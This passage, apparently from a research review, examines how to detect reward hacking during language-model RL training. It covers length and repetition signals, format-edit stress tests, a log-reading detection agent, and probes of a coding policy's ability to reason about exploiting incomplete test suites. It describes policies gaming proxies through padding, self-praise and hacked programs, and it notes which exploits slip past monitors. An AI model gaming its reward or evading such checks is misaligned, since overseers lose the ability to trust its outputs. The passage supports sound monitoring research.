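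where R is the final reward minus what PPO had predicted just before the end. If R is −0.5, this comes to 0.01 for a wrong answer with 1,000 tokens and 0.005 for one with 2,000. Longer wrong answers thus have a smaller loss. For right answers the sign is reversed, and shorter ones have the advantage.

The researchers treat the link between falling loss and rising length as direct evidence that the loss causes the growth. That conclusion seems too strong, because the formula makes the loss fall whenever wrong answers get longer, whatever the reason. The growth under a constant reward is better evidence, although it comes from only four problems.

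The choice of algorithm also affects length. With GRPO, the group-based method behind DeepSeek-R1, the reward has no effect if every answer to a question fails. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO on unsolvable problems, only the KL penalty still influenced the policy, and the length of the shortest answers collapsed. If only some answers fail, GRPO makes the policy less likely to stop where the failed ones stopped, which encourages longer answers.

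Length growth caused by the loss indicates that the training problems are hard, not that the policy is exploiting the proxy. A developer could try to separate the two causes by grouping the prompts. The loss should lengthen answers most on prompts that the policy mostly fails, and the proxy should lengthen them most on prompts where longer answers score higher than shorter ones.

Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers across different problems would be misleading, because hard problems probably require more work and also cause more errors. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the untrained version of Fatemi and colleagues' model averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. They take this as a sign that concise reasoning is more accurate, but differences in difficulty would probably produce the same pattern.

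### Repetition

Coste and colleagues published repetitive answers only from the final policy, but Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) tracked repetition throughout training in *Linking Process to Outcome*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with three reward models that each score every reasoning step, and plotted proxy reward, answer length, repetition and accuracy together.

To measure repetition, they removed code and formulas from each answer, calculated 1 − distinct-2 and 1 − distinct-3, and took the larger value as the *repeat score*. Any repeated three-word sequence contains a repeated two-word sequence, so the two-word value is almost always the larger. The repeat score therefore tends to look worse in longer texts, as distinct-2 does.

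With two of the reward models, the proxy reward rose quickly while accuracy declined. Answers became extremely long, and their repeat scores came close to the maximum of 1. Length alone can't explain these scores, since ordinary prose would stay well below 1 even at the limit of 8,192 tokens. These reward models apparently rewarded restated steps as if they were new reasoning. Training remained stable with the third reward model, which the researchers designed themselves and which scores each step by the probability that it is correct given that all the earlier steps were.

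Zhang and colleagues describe the higher reward, repetition and lower accuracy as happening together, and don't calculate lead times. Their comparison is good evidence that repetition distinguishes these failed runs from the healthy one, but it doesn't show that a repetition alarm would have gone off before accuracy fell.

Their examples suggest that measuring the end of each answer separately should detect repetition sooner, while the loops are still short. In one example, the policy begins with a sensible solution and then writes "Let's solve the first 9 terms" over and over. If the last 100 tokens of a 1,000-token answer are a loop like this, the repeat score for the whole answer rises by at most about 0.1, but the score for those 100 tokens alone would be close to 1.

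When Zhang and colleagues used the logarithms of the two faulty reward models' step scores, answers became much shorter instead of longer. The sign of the scores may be one reason. An extra step that scores 0.9 raises the total, but the logarithm of 0.9 is about −0.1, so the same step lowers the total when logarithms are used. The sign can't be the whole explanation, because a variant of the researchers' own reward model with positive step scores also made answers collapse.

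The number of phrases such as "let's check" and "rethink" per 1,000 tokens rose steadily in the healthy run as accuracy improved, but grew little or not at all in the two repetitive runs. An alarm based on the spread of stock phrases would have flagged the healthy run instead of the repetitive ones.

### Formatting

There is less evidence on formatting. CHERRL tracks a rigid three-part format over the course of training, but Wang and colleagues deliberately added a reward for it, so it may not resemble formatting that drifts on its own. Hou and colleagues noticed that after reinforcement learning, their assistant sometimes produced invalid JSON, a structured format that other programs read. They give no counts and don't say when the problem began. They suspect that the reward model couldn't judge such fine details, or that the prompts differed too much from the earlier training data. They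 addressed the problem by continuing to train on a small number of human-written answers alongside the reward.

This kind of drift would hardly show in an overall average. If 2% of prompts ask for JSON and the failure rate on them rises from 1% to 20%, invalid JSON still appears in only 0.4% of all answers. A developer who depends on a particular format should keep a separate set of prompts that ask for it and have a program check every answer.

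Singhal and colleagues show three technical answers from before and after PPO. Two of the three gained bold headings, which none of the originals had. One of those two answered a question about Symbian phones with numbered instructions for Android. Three examples are too few to establish a trend, but they show that better formatting can accompany an answer about the wrong product.

### Rebuilding a gold reward from surface features

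Some surface features track quality, up to a point. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried to write a formula that could replace a gold reward, an approach they call "reverse reward engineering". They trained policies with PPO on different formulas for up to 5,000 steps. Every 500 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 805 prompts with a 34-billion-parameter gold model. A formula succeeded if the gold reward kept rising along with the formula's score.

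The first reward was length alone, calculated as the number of words divided by 100. This was then multiplied by variety (distinct-3), to penalize repetition, and by a measure of how relevant the answer is to the question. For questions with a definite answer, the full formula drops the reward for length and compares the response with a reference answer instead.

The table gives results for one of the two datasets. The rank correlation compares the formula's score with the gold reward across checkpoints. It is 1 if the two always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

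| Reward used in training | Average tokens | Four-word repetition | Relevant sentences | Rank correlation with gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 126 | 0.05 | 85.9% | – |
| Length | 351 | 0.32 | 76.5% | −0.66 |
| Length × variety | 285 | 0.17 | 81.6% | 0.05 |
| Length × variety × relevance | 305 | 0.13 | 84.8% | 0.86 |
| Full formula | 243 | 0.09 | 85.1% | 0.99 |
| Gold model | 220 | 0.08 | 85.3% | – |

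With length alone as the reward, gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then declined for the rest of the run. Kim and Seo suggest that Singhal and colleagues saw only benefits from a length reward because they stopped at 400 steps or earlier. That is plausible, but the reward formulas also differ. Singhal and colleagues' reward peaks at a target length, while Kim and Seo's has no upper limit.

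In the length-only run, the proxy reward is itself a surface feature. The proxy kept improving, so average length must have kept rising both before and after the gold peak. Whether a length alarm would have come early or late depends entirely on its threshold.

The policy trained on the gold model had no proxy reward to overoptimize, but its answers still became about 75% longer, so an alarm set at 1.5 times the starting length would have gone off falsely. The length-only policy's answers were 1.6 times as long as the gold-trained policy's, but their repetition score was four times as high, so repetition separates the two policies better than length does. These values come from finished policies, and the gap may have been much smaller when gold reward peaked.

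The full formula's correlation of 0.99 comes from only about ten checkpoints, and the formula needs reference answers and a language model to classify the questions. On RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better of two answers, it was right only 59.5% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the gold model. More importantly for monitoring, Kim and Seo tested each formula in runs that trained on it. A policy exploiting some other proxy could score well on length, variety and relevance while getting its facts wrong.

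The type of question matters as well. On standard language tasks, the score of the length-only policy trained on the paper's other dataset fell from 34.9 to 7.4. The policy trained with the full formula stayed at 34.9, while even the gold-trained policy dropped to 17.3. The score measures overlap with a reference answer, so extra text lowers it even when the content is correct. But extra text is often unwelcome on such tasks anyway, so length is worth plotting separately for questions with short, definite answers. If the health assistant starts using three paragraphs to state how many milligrams are in a tablet, the extra length is probably padding.

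## Tests of warnings computed from outputs

In the runs in the previous section, length and repetition changed alongside quality, but the researchers didn't build warnings from those changes. Three studies from 2026 measured how well a detector could predict or find exploitation, mostly from the policy's outputs and their scores.

### Predicting which answers will get worse

Abahana tried to predict reward-hacking transitions, in which an answer's proxy reward rises while the main judge's score falls, from the earlier checkpoint alone. Abahana used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. The measurements were the earlier answer's proxy reward, its scores from two AI judges, the gap between those scores, the reward model's uncertainty, KL divergence, length, variety of wording and repetition. Abahana fitted the model on 70% of the 1,920 transitions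 and tested it on the other 30%.

The model reached a *ROC-AUC* (area under the ROC curve) of 0.821, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen hacking transition a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-hacking one. Guessing would score 0.5. But only 6.6% of the test transitions were reward hacking, and when a problem is this rare, most alarms can be false even if the ROC-AUC is high. *Average precision*, which averages the precision at each point where the model finds another true case, was 0.256, compared with about 0.066 for guessing.

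At the threshold Abahana used, the model flagged 180 of the 576 transitions in the test set and found 30 of the 38 cases of reward hacking, for a precision of 0.167 and a recall of 0.789. Someone who checked every flagged transition would read 31% of the test set to find 79% of the reward hacking. Abahana recommends the model for this kind of triage but not for certifying that a run is safe. A second model, a random forest, had almost the same ROC-AUC but flagged only 17 transitions, four of them correctly.

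The warning comes one checkpoint ahead, or 100 to 400 steps in the transitions Abahana lists. It concerns the answer to one prompt, so it doesn't predict when average quality will peak.

These are the main weights in the logistic model. The last column gives the factor that multiplies the odds of reward hacking when a measurement is one standard deviation higher and the others stay the same.

| Measurement of the earlier answer | Coefficient | Change in odds |
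|---|---|---|
| Main judge's score | 0.959 | × 2.6 |
| Length | 0.484 | × 1.6 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.447 | × 1.6 |
| Proxy reward | −0.432 | × 0.65 |
| Repeated three-word sequences | −0.339 | × 0.71 |
| Distinct-2 | −0.285 | × 0.75 |
| KL divergence | −0.276 | × 0.76 |
| Second judge's score | −0.158 | × 0.85 |

Length and distinct-1 have the largest weights of any surface features. More repetition is associated with lower risk, the opposite of the relationship a repetition alarm relies on. Distinct-1 and distinct-2 have opposite signs even though they measure nearly the same thing. This often happens when a regression includes closely related measurements, and it means the individual weights aren't reliable. Long answers with little repetition may also have been better answers, with more quality to lose.

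Length alone is a much weaker warning. Answers averaged 59.3 words after a reward-hacking transition and 52.4 after other transitions, and the correlation between length and reward hacking was only 0.083. That correlation slightly understates the difference, because rare events tend to produce small correlations. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, which would give a ROC-AUC of about 0.59 if lengths were normally distributed.

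The change in length, which a drift monitor tracks, was even less informative. Answers became about four words shorter in reward-hacking transitions and about three words shorter in the others, for a correlation of −0.018. However, the most aggressive training runs limited answers to 96 tokens, which left little room for padding.

### A high score tends to be followed by a lower one

The best predictor of reward hacking in Abahana's model is a high earlier score from the main judge. This is suspicious because a transition counts as reward hacking only if that same score then falls.

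*Regression to the mean* (2005), an article in the *International Journal of Epidemiology*, explains how natural variation can look like real change. Unusually high or low measurements tend to be followed by ones closer to the average, and the effect is larger when the measurements are noisier.

Suppose an answer never changes, a judge scores it 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability each time, and the proxy reward rises half the time for unrelated reasons. After a 6, the next score is lower two times in three, so the transition counts as reward hacking one time in three. This happens one time in six after a 5 and never after a 4. The earlier judge score would therefore predict reward hacking with a ROC-AUC of about 0.77, even though the answer's quality never changes.

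Several of the coefficients fit this explanation. The proxy reward's coefficient is negative, which fits because a low reward is more likely to rise next time. The second judge's coefficient is also negative. That makes sense if the main judge's high score was partly luck, because a high score from the second judge suggests that the answer really was good, so the main judge's score is less likely to drop. If good answers were at risk because they had more to lose, a high score from either judge should increase the risk.

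The number of transitions in each class also suggests a lot of noise. Both scores changed in 448 transitions. The proxy rose and the judge's score fell in 127 of these, the reverse happened in 122, both rose in 100 and both fell in 99. If the two scores had moved independently, there would have been about 115 cases of reward hacking, only slightly fewer than the actual 127.

Abahana's data allow a rough estimate of the judge's noise. Some of the policies came from supervised fine-tuning or from *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reinforcement-learning loop. In the 512 transitions from these policies, the proxy reward and the judge's score never both changed, but one of them changed in 94. Most of these were probably cases in which the judge gave the same text two different scores. If noise changes 18% of scores,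 half of them downward, and the proxy rises half the time, noise alone would cause nearly 5% of transitions to be labeled as reward hacking, compared with the 9% labeled that way in the PPO runs.

Abahana's data split creates a separate problem because transitions from the same prompts and training runs appear in both the training and the test data. The rate of reward hacking ranged from zero in the DPO and supervised settings to 14.5% in the most aggressive PPO setting. Based on Abahana's counts, a model given only each transition's setting would reach a ROC-AUC of about 0.75. The logistic model doesn't receive the setting, but KL and uncertainty may indicate it. The model could also learn which prompts tend to produce reward hacking, because 38 of the 64 prompts had more than one reward-hacking transition. Abahana acknowledges that the result doesn't show whether the model would work on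 new prompts or runs.

Regression to the mean and the data split could therefore explain most of the 0.821, though it's hard to say how much. One could test this by drawing two sets of answers from a single checkpoint and treating them as a transition. No training happens between the two sets, so any apparent success at predicting reward hacking would come from noise. Abahana also didn't test a model that used surface features alone, which would have been the most relevant result for a monitor that needs little compute.

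### Changing the format and scoring the answer again

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes a detector that edits the outputs as well as measuring them. If a judge gives an answer a higher score because of its headers, removing the headers while keeping the meaning should lower the score. The covariance between headers and reward can't show that headers cause the higher score, because good answers may happen to contain more headers.

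The Evaluator Stress Test makes five format edits to each answer, such as turning paragraphs into bulleted lists or removing headers, and keeps the number of tokens within 5% of the original. It also makes five content edits, which reword the answer or extract its key information but leave the format alone. It then calculates

G = F / (F + C + ε),

where F is the average drop in the judge's score after the format edits, C is the average drop after the content edits, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The test flags an answer if G exceeds a threshold, normally 0.6.

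Suppose one of the health assistant's answers scores 8.0. The format edits lower the score to 7.4 on average, and the content edits lower it to 7.8. F is 0.6, C is 0.2 and G is about 0.75, so the test flags the answer.

Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range when an edit raises the score. In their own example of format exploitation, F is 0.31 and C is −0.12, which makes G about 1.6. If F had been 0.10, G would have been about −5, and the answer would have passed the test even though only its format was helping its score.

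The content edits are also a questionable comparison. An automatic check rejects any edit that changes the meaning too much, including content edits. A judge that scores meaning should therefore give the edited answer about the same score as the original, whether the answer is good or bad. C would then be close to zero, and even a small positive F would push G toward 1.

Akter and colleagues combined the stress test with two other detectors. One tracks how well the judge's scores agree with human ratings, and the other flags correct answers with invalid reasoning. They sampled outputs at ten checkpoints in each of 32 conditions: four tasks, two sizes of Llama 3 model, two training methods (DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback) and two AI judges. Three people labeled 1,200 response pairs in total, and 17.1% of these involved gaming, where the answer exploited the judge.

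The results below are *F1 scores*, which combine precision and recall and are high only if both are.

| Method | Information beyond the text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | None | 0.534 |
| Format features, such as bullets and headers | None | 0.565 |
| Correlation tracking, without the stress test | Human ratings | 0.694 |
| Full method without correlation tracking | Extra judge scores | 0.706 |
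| Full method | Human ratings and extra judge scores | 0.734 |

Warnings based on simple counts did worst, and knowing how edits change the judge's scores helped a lot. The fourth row suggests that developers can get most of the benefit without human ratings at each checkpoint.

It's unclear how poorly simple counts such as length perform, because Akter and colleagues report the same figures, 0.534 for length and 0.734 for the stress test, as both F1 scores and ROC-AUCs, and they are unlikely to be right for both. If 17.1% of the answers are gaming the judge, flagging every answer gives an F1 of only 0.29, so an F1 of 0.534 would make length fairly useful, while a ROC-AUC of 0.534 would make it barely better than guessing. The reported precision and recall for length, 0.521 and 0.548, would normally go with a ROC-AUC above 0.7 at this rate of gaming. The ranking of the methods may well still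 be correct.

The full method's overall F1 also appears as both 0.734 and 0.763. The higher figure matches the result for summarization with GPT-4 as the judge, so 0.734 is probably the correct overall result.

### Where the three-checkpoint lead comes from

Akter and colleagues report a median early warning of three checkpoints, with an interquartile range of two to four. This warning comes from correlation tracking, which needs human ratings. The same early warning would be very useful if it came from edits to the format.

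The detailed example uses models trained to summarize online posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. With a Llama judge, it fell from 0.79 to 0.58. The alarm goes off when a drop in the correlation exceeds the average drop by more than two standard deviations. This happened at checkpoint 4 with the GPT-4 judge and at checkpoint 3 with the Llama judge.

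Correlation tracking takes much less work outside language. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, used it on video games and simulated robots, where a program can often calculate the true objective, such as whether the agent finished the game. For open-ended text, people have to rate new answers as training goes on. A developer with those ratings can plot human approval directly and doesn't need a substitute for it.

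The correlation between a judge's scores and human ratings can fall even when the judge is as accurate as before. If training turns nearly all the bad summaries into good ones, human ratings will vary less, which can lower the correlation.

Akter and colleagues also measure the lead to a late event, the point where the policy's human win rate falls below 50%. A win rate could peak at 70% and decline for several checkpoints before reaching that point, so an alarm three checkpoints before it might still come after the gold peak.

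The timing also conflicts with their own instructions for using the method, which reserve checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration, with no alarms, and start monitoring at checkpoint 6. The alarms at checkpoints 3 and 4 therefore could not have gone off during training. If human approval dropped below 50% around checkpoint 7, an alarm during training would have come at most one checkpoint earlier.

There may also be too few labels to date anything precisely. Spreading 1,200 labeled pairs evenly over 320 checkpoints gives fewer than four per checkpoint, which is not enough to estimate a correlation or a win rate for a single run.

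The two detailed summarization runs used DPO, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that DPO can also lead to severe overoptimization, but the features may drift at different times than they do under reinforcement learning. Half of the 32 conditions used reinforcement learning, and detection was only slightly less accurate in those. Akter and colleagues report one median lead for all the conditions, so the lead under reinforcement learning could be shorter or longer.

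### False alarms and exploits that leave the format alone

The full method wrongly flagged about 6.2% of answers, but a developer also needs to know how often it would interrupt a healthy run. Akter and colleagues' rule is to intervene when more than 10% of a batch is flagged. If errors are independent, a batch of 100 answers, none of which exploits the judge, has about a 4.6% chance of more than ten false flags at each checkpoint. About one healthy run in five would then trigger the rule at least once over checkpoints 6 to 10.

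In one experiment, researchers responded to alarms by penalizing formatting, switching judges at random or filtering the data. The human win rate rose from 52.1% to 60.4%, compared with 54.2% for a control run that received only extra compute. This suggests that the interventions worked, but it doesn't show that the timing of the alarms mattered. The researchers didn't test a formatting penalty applied from the first step, which might have done just as well.

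Akter and colleagues tried the stress test on 150 examples each of confident false statements, agreement with a user's mistakes, and invented citations. It detected only 14%, 12% and 18% of them, respectively, compared with 76% of the cases that depended on format. Correlation tracking detected 67% to 71%, since human raters can notice that an answer is wrong even when its layout is plain.

If the health assistant's policy learned to reassure every user, it could become dangerous without producing more lists, and both the stress test and a count of formatting features would probably miss the change.

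### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues had a better way to check their detector's dates, because each CHERRL run has a known, planted shortcut and a reference date for when exploitation of it begins. Their detector is a language-model agent that searches the training log. It can see each step's prompts, outputs, rubrics and proxy scores, but not the clean reward, the bonus or which shortcut they planted.

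The agent typically works as follows:

1. It compares outputs from early and late in training and looks for a suspicious difference.
2. It writes a small program to count the suspected pattern at several steps.
3. It finds the stretch of training where the count rises and examines the steps in between more closely.
4. It reads high-scoring answers from around that point and reports a date with its evidence.

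The agent is supposed to finish without raising an alarm if it can't confirm any suspicion. Wang and colleagues compared it with a fixed monitor, which used the same language model to read three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The fixed monitor judged each step separately and couldn't count patterns or go back for more examples.

| Planted shortcut | Reference onset | Agent's date | Fixed monitor's date |
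|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring tone, HealthBench | 68 | 75 | No alarm |
| Stock closing, HealthBench | 91 | 86 | No alarm |
| Planted words, VerInstruct | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Rigid format, VerInstruct | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 | 454 | No alarm |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent's errors total 120 steps, 82 of them from the format run. That run's reference interval extends to step 443, so the agent's choice of step 383 isn't clearly wrong. Its errors in the other five runs averaged fewer than eight steps.

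The fixed monitor missed all three HealthBench runs. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears across the answers. Sampling was also a problem, because if a shortcut appears in 20% of answers, there is about a 51% chance that none of three examples contains it. Giving the monitor the proxy scores didn't help. It missed the same three runs, and its total error on the others rose from 217 to 300 steps.

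The fixed monitor's date for self-praise on VerInstruct was 146 steps before the reference onset, which is more likely to reflect instability than early warning. Across repeated trials on four of the runs, the monitor's dates had a typical spread of about 160 steps, compared with about eight for the agent's.

None of the agent's dates is an early warning either, including the two that fall before the reference onset, because the agent reads the whole log after training has finished. When it dated self-praise to step 454, six steps before the reference, it had already read hundreds of answers from later steps. Those later answers are important to its method, because a pattern is easiest to see once it has become common.

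Reading less of the log led the agent to date the onset later. When Wang and colleagues allowed only a few tool calls, the agent often placed the onset near the end of training. In a development trial with another model, the agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and dated the onset of the planted words to step 631, over 500 steps late.

A real test of early warning would run the agent repeatedly, giving it only the log up to the current step. One search cost about five cents, so 25 searches during a run would cost little more than a dollar. But the agent would also have 25 chances to raise a false alarm. Without control runs, a detector that always finds something would have looked just as good in this test.

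### How the three tests compare

| Test | What it predicts or finds | Information needed | Lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level model | Whether an answer's proxy reward will rise while its judge score falls | Earlier scores from the proxy and two judges, plus uncertainty, KL and surface features | One checkpoint | 150 of 538 other transitions, or 28% |
| Evaluator Stress Test with correlation tracking | Answers that exploit the judge, and a later fall in human approval | Judge scores for edited answers, and human ratings for the reported lead | Median of three checkpoints before the win rate falls below 50% | About 6% of answers; no rate for healthy runs |
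| CHERRL's detection agent | When a planted shortcut became common | The complete log of prompts, outputs, rubrics and proxy scores | None, because it works after training | Not measured |

The lead times in the table refer to different events, so they can't be ranked. Only the first test has a false-alarm rate that matches its prediction, and none of the tests measured how often a healthy run would set off an alarm.

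The false-alarm rate can vary widely between signals. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated training jobs, a rule based on the evaluation score stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs. A rule triggered by a plateau in the training loss stopped 24.7% of them and caught only 38.3% of the runs that were going bad, because the loss leveled off in both kinds of run. Surface features could easily have the same weakness, since they also drift in both.

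### Surface features on their own

The direct evidence on surface features alone consists of two results. Akter and colleagues' counts of length and formatting did worse than every method that used more information. In Abahana's data, length differed slightly between reward-hacking transitions and others, and the change in length hardly differed. Neither study tested whether average length or formatting changes before the gold peak, so these experiments provide no measured lead time for either feature.

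Both studies classified individual answers. A monitor could do better by averaging over many answers, though this probably wouldn't help much in Abahana's data. If a fifth of the answers exploited the proxy and were a third of a standard deviation longer than the rest, average length would rise by about 0.07 standard deviations. With 400 answers at each checkpoint, that is about one standard error, which is too small to notice.

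Stronger padding would be easier to see but might still be mistaken for normal progress. Akter and colleagues describe answers that became 40% longer without adding information. If a fifth of the health assistant's answers grew this way, average length would rise by only 8%, much less than it often rises when training is going well.

The results in CHERRL are more encouraging for specific features. The agent closely dated the start of most shortcuts from the outputs and proxy scores, often by counting a phrase such as "feel free" or a word such as "empower". General features sometimes misled other detectors. A general-purpose coding agent relied on growing length and dated the start of self-praise on HealthBench to step 158, about 300 steps too early. Another relied on formatting marks and dated the start of the rigid format to step 121, 180 steps too early. Ordinary drift in length and formatting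 had probably begun long before the exploitation.

The shortcuts were planted as visible patterns, so this test favors any method based on text. It still suggests that developers should look for the particular phrases spreading in a run instead of relying only on general measures such as length. Beigi and colleagues questioned the policy directly and got about 40 steps of warning before sustained hacking.

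Searching for phrases can raise false alarms, because a log contains thousands of them and some will become more common in any run. If the developer checks 1,000 phrases and each has a 1% chance of passing the alarm threshold in a healthy run, about ten will pass it. A phrase alarm would therefore need a stricter threshold than a single length alarm, which would give somewhat less lead time. To set that threshold, the developer would have to run the entire search on healthy runs.

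## Signals from inside the policy and the reward model

A policy may learn how to exploit its reward before it does so often enough to change the average length of its answers or the frequency of a phrase. Measuring what the policy has learned, or how the reward model responds to its outputs, could then give an earlier warning than measuring the text. The 40-step warning that Beigi and colleagues got by questioning their policy is the most detailed evidence for this idea.

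### Three abilities in a coding model

Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on about 3,200 programming problems. An incomplete test suite with three known weaknesses supplied the proxy reward, and a complete one supplied the gold reward. They tracked three abilities, which they call PRIME after the initials of the paper's title:

- *Correctness self-assessment* is judging whether a program solves the task.
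- *Proxy recognition* is predicting whether an incomplete test suite would accept the program.
- *Exploit reasoning* is explaining how a program could pass such a suite without solving the task.

At each checkpoint, the policy saw the same problems with the same finished programs and answered one question per ability. The programs included correct solutions, partly correct ones, ordinary failures and hacks. The policy didn't see any test results. Two AI judges graded its answers from 0 to 5, and people who checked a sample agreed with 92% of the judges' labels. Because the programs never change, a rise in the grades can't come from changes in the programs the policy writes.

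The signal for judging correctness crossed the study's threshold of 0.25 near step 27. The signal for predicting the proxy crossed it near step 47, and the signal for exploit reasoning crossed it near step 103. Sustained hacking began near step 164.

The combined score is the share of hacks in the fixed set for which the policy's answers to all three questions each get a grade of at least 4. The score reached the 0.35 threshold near step 124, which gives the lead of 40 steps. Beigi and colleagues describe this threshold as a way to summarize the curves, and they report the same order of events at nearby thresholds.

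The combined score also helped to forecast hacking at checkpoints that still looked clean. The researchers grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by their current hack rate and combined score, then looked at the hack rate 20 steps later:

| Combined score now | Hack rate now below 5% | Hack rate now 5–15% | Hack rate now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
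| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

A checkpoint with almost no hacking but a high combined score was closer to sustained hacking than one that already hacked in 15–30% of cases but had a low score. Sustained hacking was about 20 steps away at a score of about 0.55, and more than 60 steps away at a score of about 0.15.

The table doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. The combined score rises during training, so among checkpoints with little hacking, those with high scores are probably the later ones. If most runs of a recipe start hacking around step 164, a rule based only on the step number might forecast hacking almost as well. One could test this by checking whether, at the same step, runs with higher scores start hacking sooner.

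Asking the policy questions would have given more warning than reading its written reasoning. About a third of the exploit reasoning that the questions brought out did not appear in what the policy wrote while solving problems.

The first ability's name is a little misleading, because the judges reward a clear and specific assessment without checking whether it is right. This ability crossed its threshold at step 27, but at step 40 the policy's reasoning still treated 82% of the fixed hacks as correct solutions. It identified the program as wrong in only 11% of cases, a share that rose to 34% by step 80 and 74% by step 200. The early crossing may therefore mean only that the policy had begun to give more definite answers.

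### Measuring the abilities before the policy answers

Beigi and colleagues also looked for the three abilities in the policy's *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the policy started its answer. For each ability, they subtracted the average activations for questions the policy went on to answer badly from the average for questions it went on to answer well. This difference defines a direction, and a checkpoint scores higher the further its activations lie along it.

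These scores emerged near steps 22, 43 and 96, between four and seven steps before the corresponding answers crossed their thresholds. The choice of thresholds could easily produce such a small lead, since the activation scores and the judges' grades have different scales. The researchers also calculated the directions at step 200, when hacking was already common, and applied them to earlier checkpoints, so a developer at step 22 of a new run wouldn't have them yet.

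The directions seem to contribute to hacking. When Beigi and colleagues removed all three from the activations, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without a test suite to exploit fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. But removing them also led to more ordinary failures.

### The gold peak came before the combined score

The 40-step lead is relative to sustained hacking. The gold pass rate had already peaked near step 100, so the lead times look quite different when measured against that date:

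| Signal | Step | Lead over gold peak | Lead over sustained hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness, activations | 22 | 78 | 142 |
| Judging correctness, answers | 27 | 73 | 137 |
| Predicting the proxy, activations | 43 | 57 | 121 |
| Predicting the proxy, answers | 47 | 53 | 117 |
| Exploit reasoning, activations | 96 | 4 | 68 |
| Exploit reasoning, answers | 103 | −3 | 61 |
| Combined score | 124 | −24 | 40 |

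The combined score gives warning before hacking becomes visible, but only after quality has started to fall. Exploit reasoning can't be placed before or after the gold peak, because the peak's position isn't precise enough to separate step 96 from step 103.

This order makes sense because the combined score requires good answers to all three questions, so it depends on the ability that develops slowest, exploit reasoning. But the early decline in gold reward came partly from programs that passed only some of the gold tests, and a policy can learn to write those without understanding any exploit if it receives more reward for passing the easier tests.

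An alarm at step 124 could still help a developer who had saved every checkpoint. They could stop the run before hacking became dominant, then use a gold evaluation to find the best earlier checkpoint. This would waste little computation compared with letting the run continue to step 200. But in this run, the combined score doesn't give advance warning that quality will fall.

### Do the first two abilities also rise in healthy training?

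Only the abilities to judge correctness and predict the proxy clearly crossed their thresholds before the gold peak, but one would expect both to improve in a healthy run too. A better programmer can usually say more about whether a program works, and anyone who knows that it works can predict that most test suites will accept it. The policy's own gold pass rate was still rising at both crossings.

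The abilities are also only loosely connected to exploit reasoning. Grades for judging correctness had a rank correlation of 0.28 with grades for exploit reasoning, compared with 0.58 for predicting the proxy. About 40% of the examples had high grades for the first two abilities, but 23% had high grades for all three.

Beigi and colleagues don't report the best control, which would be a run trained on the gold reward from the first step, with the three abilities plotted throughout. In their closest comparison, they copied the policy at step 180 and continued training it with different rewards. With the gold reward, the hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, and many more programs passed both suites. Yet the combined score only fell from 0.74 at the switch to 0.71 at the end, so an alarm set at 0.35 would have stayed on while the policy was improving.

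Even so, the score seems to measure whether the policy could exploit the proxy, whether or not it is currently doing so. When the original proxy was restored after 80 steps of gold training, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. But because this policy had already learned to hack, the comparison can't show whether gold training alone would produce a high score.

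Two other comparisons are more encouraging. With random rewards after step 180, the combined score fell back to about 0.15, which the paper treats as the level of an honest policy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same exploitable proxy ended with a combined score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%. That run is the closest thing to a control that was healthy from the start, although such a small model may have been too weak to answer the questions.

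Among larger models, the final score did not reliably indicate how much a model hacked. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the highest combined score in the comparison, 0.82, but a hack rate of 48%. The main 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 and had a hack rate of 65%. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training partly suppressed hacking in the Llama model without removing its ability to hack.

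There is better evidence that exploit reasoning is specific to hacking. In three of the branches from step 180, the researchers fixed two of the test suite's three weaknesses. Hacking shifted to the remaining weakness, and reasoning about that weakness rose 12 to 17 steps before hacks using it did. There is no comparable evidence for the two abilities that give the earliest warning of the gold peak, so their early rise may only reflect progress in coding.

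The study doesn't show whether surface features would have done better. It uses program length only as a control when correlating the three abilities, not as a rival warning. Controlling for length is worthwhile because the judges' grading scale rewards detailed explanations, and answers can become more detailed in any kind of training.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak AI judge with a stronger one in their medical runs, the kind of control that the PRIME study lacks. They also proposed a signal called the *self-internalization gap*, which uses the policy's own probabilities and needs no outside judge.

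The idea is to compare what the policy writes when it can see the rubric with what it would write without it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Put the rubric for each of 300 prompts into the policy's instructions and sample 10 answers.
2. Calculate the average log probability per token of each answer, with the rubric still visible.
3. Calculate it again for the same answer with only the user's question visible.
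4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, and average over all the answers.

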